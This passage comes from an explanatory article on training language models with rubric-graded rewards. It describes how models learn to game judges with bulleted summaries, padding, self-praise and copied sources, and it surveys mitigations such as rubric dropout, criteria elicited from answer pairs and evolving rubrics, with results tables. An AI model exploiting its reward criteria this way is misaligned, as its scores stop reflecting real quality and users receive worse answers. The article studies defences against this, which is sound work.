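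The gap and the reference score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four runs. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while the training score did not indicate when to stop. Stopping at that point brought only a modest gain. Across the three model sizes in the medical setting, the checkpoint with the best training score had a reference score only 0.45 to 1.81% below the best. Using the gap to decide when to stop reduced that shortfall to at most 0.13%.

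The gap does not measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept narrowing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Tracking the gap can replace some of the checks by the stronger judge, but not the comparison without a rubric.

### Removing criteria at random

Once the curves diverge, the designer can go back to an earlier copy of the model and change the judge or the rubric's wording. *Rubric Dropout* describes a method aimed at slowing the exploitation from the start without changing either. At every training step, a program removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, earns nothing on the steps where that criterion is missing.

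All the answers to a question must be scored with the same criteria removed, or their rewards would not be comparable. Suppose two copies of answer B, which recommends cool water and uses clear language, are scored differently. One copy gets 1 point out of 5, or 0.2, without the water criterion, and the other gets 4 out of 6, or 0.67, without the criterion about seeing a doctor. Training would then encourage the second copy and discourage the first, although they are identical. The program therefore draws one selection of criteria, called a mask, for the whole group of answers and draws a new one at the next step.

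The researchers offer a statistical intuition for why this might work. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, so that its lead over the group is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$ in points. If each criterion disappears with probability $f$, the lead that remains has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If half the criteria are removed at random, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The signal is noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion, so a model should learn tricks more slowly, relative to broad improvements. The researchers treat this as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

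The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, in percentages.

| Model | Medicine: no dropout | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

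The science gains, up to 7 points, are fairly convincing, but the medical gains are not. Nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated only one dropout setting in the table, 50% dropout with the 4B model in medicine, and it scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second. The second score would erase the 3-point gain. Removing 60% of the criteria made the 8B model slightly worse than it was with no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task.

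Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. In science, the 8B model with 50% dropout peaked at 69.8% and then lost 16 points. The model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, well above the dropout model's late average of 57.4%. A designer who monitors the run and keeps the best copy therefore gains much less from dropout than the table suggests: about 2 points in science and almost nothing in medicine. Dropout helps more when the designer can't afford a stronger judge and the run continues.

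Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all ask for an organised answer and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria in advance and removes each group as a unit, which raises the chance of losing all three to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, but the largest gain again depends on which pair of repeated medical runs one compares, and ordinary dropout did better in the other pair.

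In the same experiments, giving more weight to criteria on which answers differ led to a score 1.2 points lower than training with fixed weights, although this method had improved HealthBench scores for Tyagi and colleagues. The researchers suspect that it concentrates pressure on the criteria that the model is learning to game. But they used a simplified version without the balancing between categories, and the 1.2-point difference is smaller than the difference between their two repeated runs.

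Dropout adds almost no computation, since the judge grades all the criteria in one call anyway and the program ignores some of the verdicts. It doesn't make the judge more accurate. At 50% dropout, GPT-4o-mini still credited 37% of the medical criteria against Claude's verdict, down from 40%. Dropout also doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks, and it can do harm by removing a safeguard. If it removed the penalty for harmful remedies on a step, training would reinforce the advice about butter as before. A designer should exempt vetoes and other safety criteria from dropout, an option that the researchers mention but did not test.

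### Adding criteria as faults appear

If the comparison without a rubric exposes an omission, someone has to write a new criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this step in training models to follow complicated instructions. The models had learned to fool the judge with stray artefacts and long evaluations of their own work, so the researchers added a fixed set of criteria against such behaviour. Their full method, which also includes a specially trained rubric writer and judge, raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points on their benchmark. Such criteria take some effort to write and cover only tricks that someone has already noticed.

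A language model can also look for new faults during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) pair answers from the current model with answers from the original model or a slightly earlier version. For each question, another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in eight pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria to add to the human-written ones for that training step.

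One of their examples is a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and the score is the same whether or not the answer adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about solubility. Someone writing the rubric in advance would have had little reason to foresee this difference between answers, but comparing the two reveals it.

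They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests and measured how often judges preferred its answers to a baseline's, in percentages.

| Training signal | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
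| The same, plus criteria from pairs (original model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (earlier version) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval score by 16 points, but adjusting for length removed the whole gain. The criteria from pairs added 2.4 to 3.5 points to the length-adjusted score, while the fixed general requirements, which take far fewer resources, added 2.3. The criteria from pairs had a clearer advantage on Arena-Hard and the unadjusted AlpacaEval score, but longer answers may account for part of it.

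Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Filling gaps therefore lowers the limit on the error, provided the new criteria belong in the rubric. One published example shows how this condition can fail. The question asks for a way to make a chemical from glyoxal, but five of the six criteria listed for one version of the method concern a protein in human neurons. This may just be a mix-up in the printed figure, but nobody reads such criteria before they affect the reward, so a real mix-up of this kind could go unnoticed.

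The method needs about nine extra model calls per question at every step. A designer who wants an expert to review new criteria could instead pause training every hundred steps, collect the criteria proposed most often, and add only those the expert approves. This would take longer to catch a new way of gaming the rubric, but it would be much safer for medical advice.

### Rubrics that take in new evidence

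Comparing answers can't reveal a fact that neither the answers nor the rubric writer supplies. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. For most questions, a separate language model first searched the web and wrote a starting rubric from what it found. During training, this rubric-writing model read each group of reports together with the sources the model in training had consulted. It then added positive criteria for useful new findings and negative ones for shared faults, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

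A program keeps the list from growing without limit by discarding any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, then keeping only the remaining ones whose scores vary most. The evolving rubrics raised average benchmark scores by up to 2 points over the starting rubrics alone, and the gap widened as training continued. Searching before writing the rubrics also helped. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, the model averaged 56.7 when trained with rubrics written after a search, 55.6 with rubrics written without one, and 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, compared with 54.7 before this training.

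The pruning rule is risky for rare faults. Once the model has stopped recommending butter, every answer passes the criterion against it, so the program deletes that criterion, even though it would discourage the model from starting again. In Shao and colleagues' design, the starting rubric stays in force throughout training, so a designer can put the safety criteria there and let the program delete only criteria added later.

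### Criteria for the best answers

Sometimes both scores stall because most answers already meet the criteria. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why mistakes among the best answers matter most. Rank all the answers that the original model might write from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Let $q(u)$ be the true rank of the answer that the reward places at rank $u$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. After ideal training, the model's chance of beating the original is

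$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

This is a weighted average of true ranks, with weights that grow exponentially towards the top of the reward's ranking. With $\beta = 0.1$, the answers that the reward places in the top tenth carry 63% of the weight, and the bottom half carries less than 1%. A rubric therefore does little damage if it puts two poor answers in the wrong order, but a great deal if it puts answer A first despite the butter.

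One method refines each rubric before training. It collects answers from strong models, scores them with the current rubric, and has GPT-4.1 identify what separates the two highest-scoring answers. GPT-4.1 then turns that difference into new or sharper criteria, and the cycle repeats. On medical questions, a model trained on rubrics written from the question alone won 21.7% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised the win rate to 22.4%, one pair of excellent answers raised it to 26.5%, and four pairs of excellent answers from a varied set of models raised it to 34.4%.

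GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons. The researchers chose it deliberately so that the rubric's writer and the final judge would have the same preferences, but the win rates therefore can't show whether other judges would agree. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, rose from 30.0 to 35.1 and give more independent support.

The method requires many answers from expensive models, but only once, and the rubric then stays fixed. However, it doesn't draw on answers from the model being trained. Excellent answers from stronger models rarely contain padding, self-praise or invented facts, so comparing them is unlikely to produce criteria that penalize these faults when a weaker model develops them later.

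### Comparing scores after a change

Any change to the rubric during training makes the training score harder to interpret. Adding penalties for false and unhelpful material to the original burn rubric raises answer B's reward from 0.5 to 0.64, even though its text has not changed, because B now earns points for avoiding those faults. Training can still work, since it compares only answers scored with the same rubric at the same step, but a graph of the average reward would show a jump even if the answers had not improved.

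Training scores can also be misleading when designers compare runs. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training scores did not always do best on outside benchmarks, although within a single run, training and benchmark scores usually rose together. They suspect this happened because the benchmarks used different judges and rubrics from those used in training.

Essay programmes avoid much of this difficulty by revising their rubrics between exams, since a change halfway through marking would hold some students to a different standard. When a programme does change a rubric, it can have examiners re-mark a set of old essays to see how much the scores change. The same method works during training. Suppose a clinician adds a criterion at step 300, and the stored answers from that step average 0.80 under the old rubric and 0.72 under the new one. If new answers to the same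 questions average 0.76 under the new rubric at step 400, the score has risen by 0.04, although comparing it with the old rubric's 0.80 would suggest a fall of 0.04.

The designer should also keep one version of the rubric unchanged for the stronger judge to use at every check, so that a single curve can track the whole run on the same scale. This version will gradually go out of date and can't detect the faults that prompted the revisions, but the comparisons without a rubric can catch some of what it misses.
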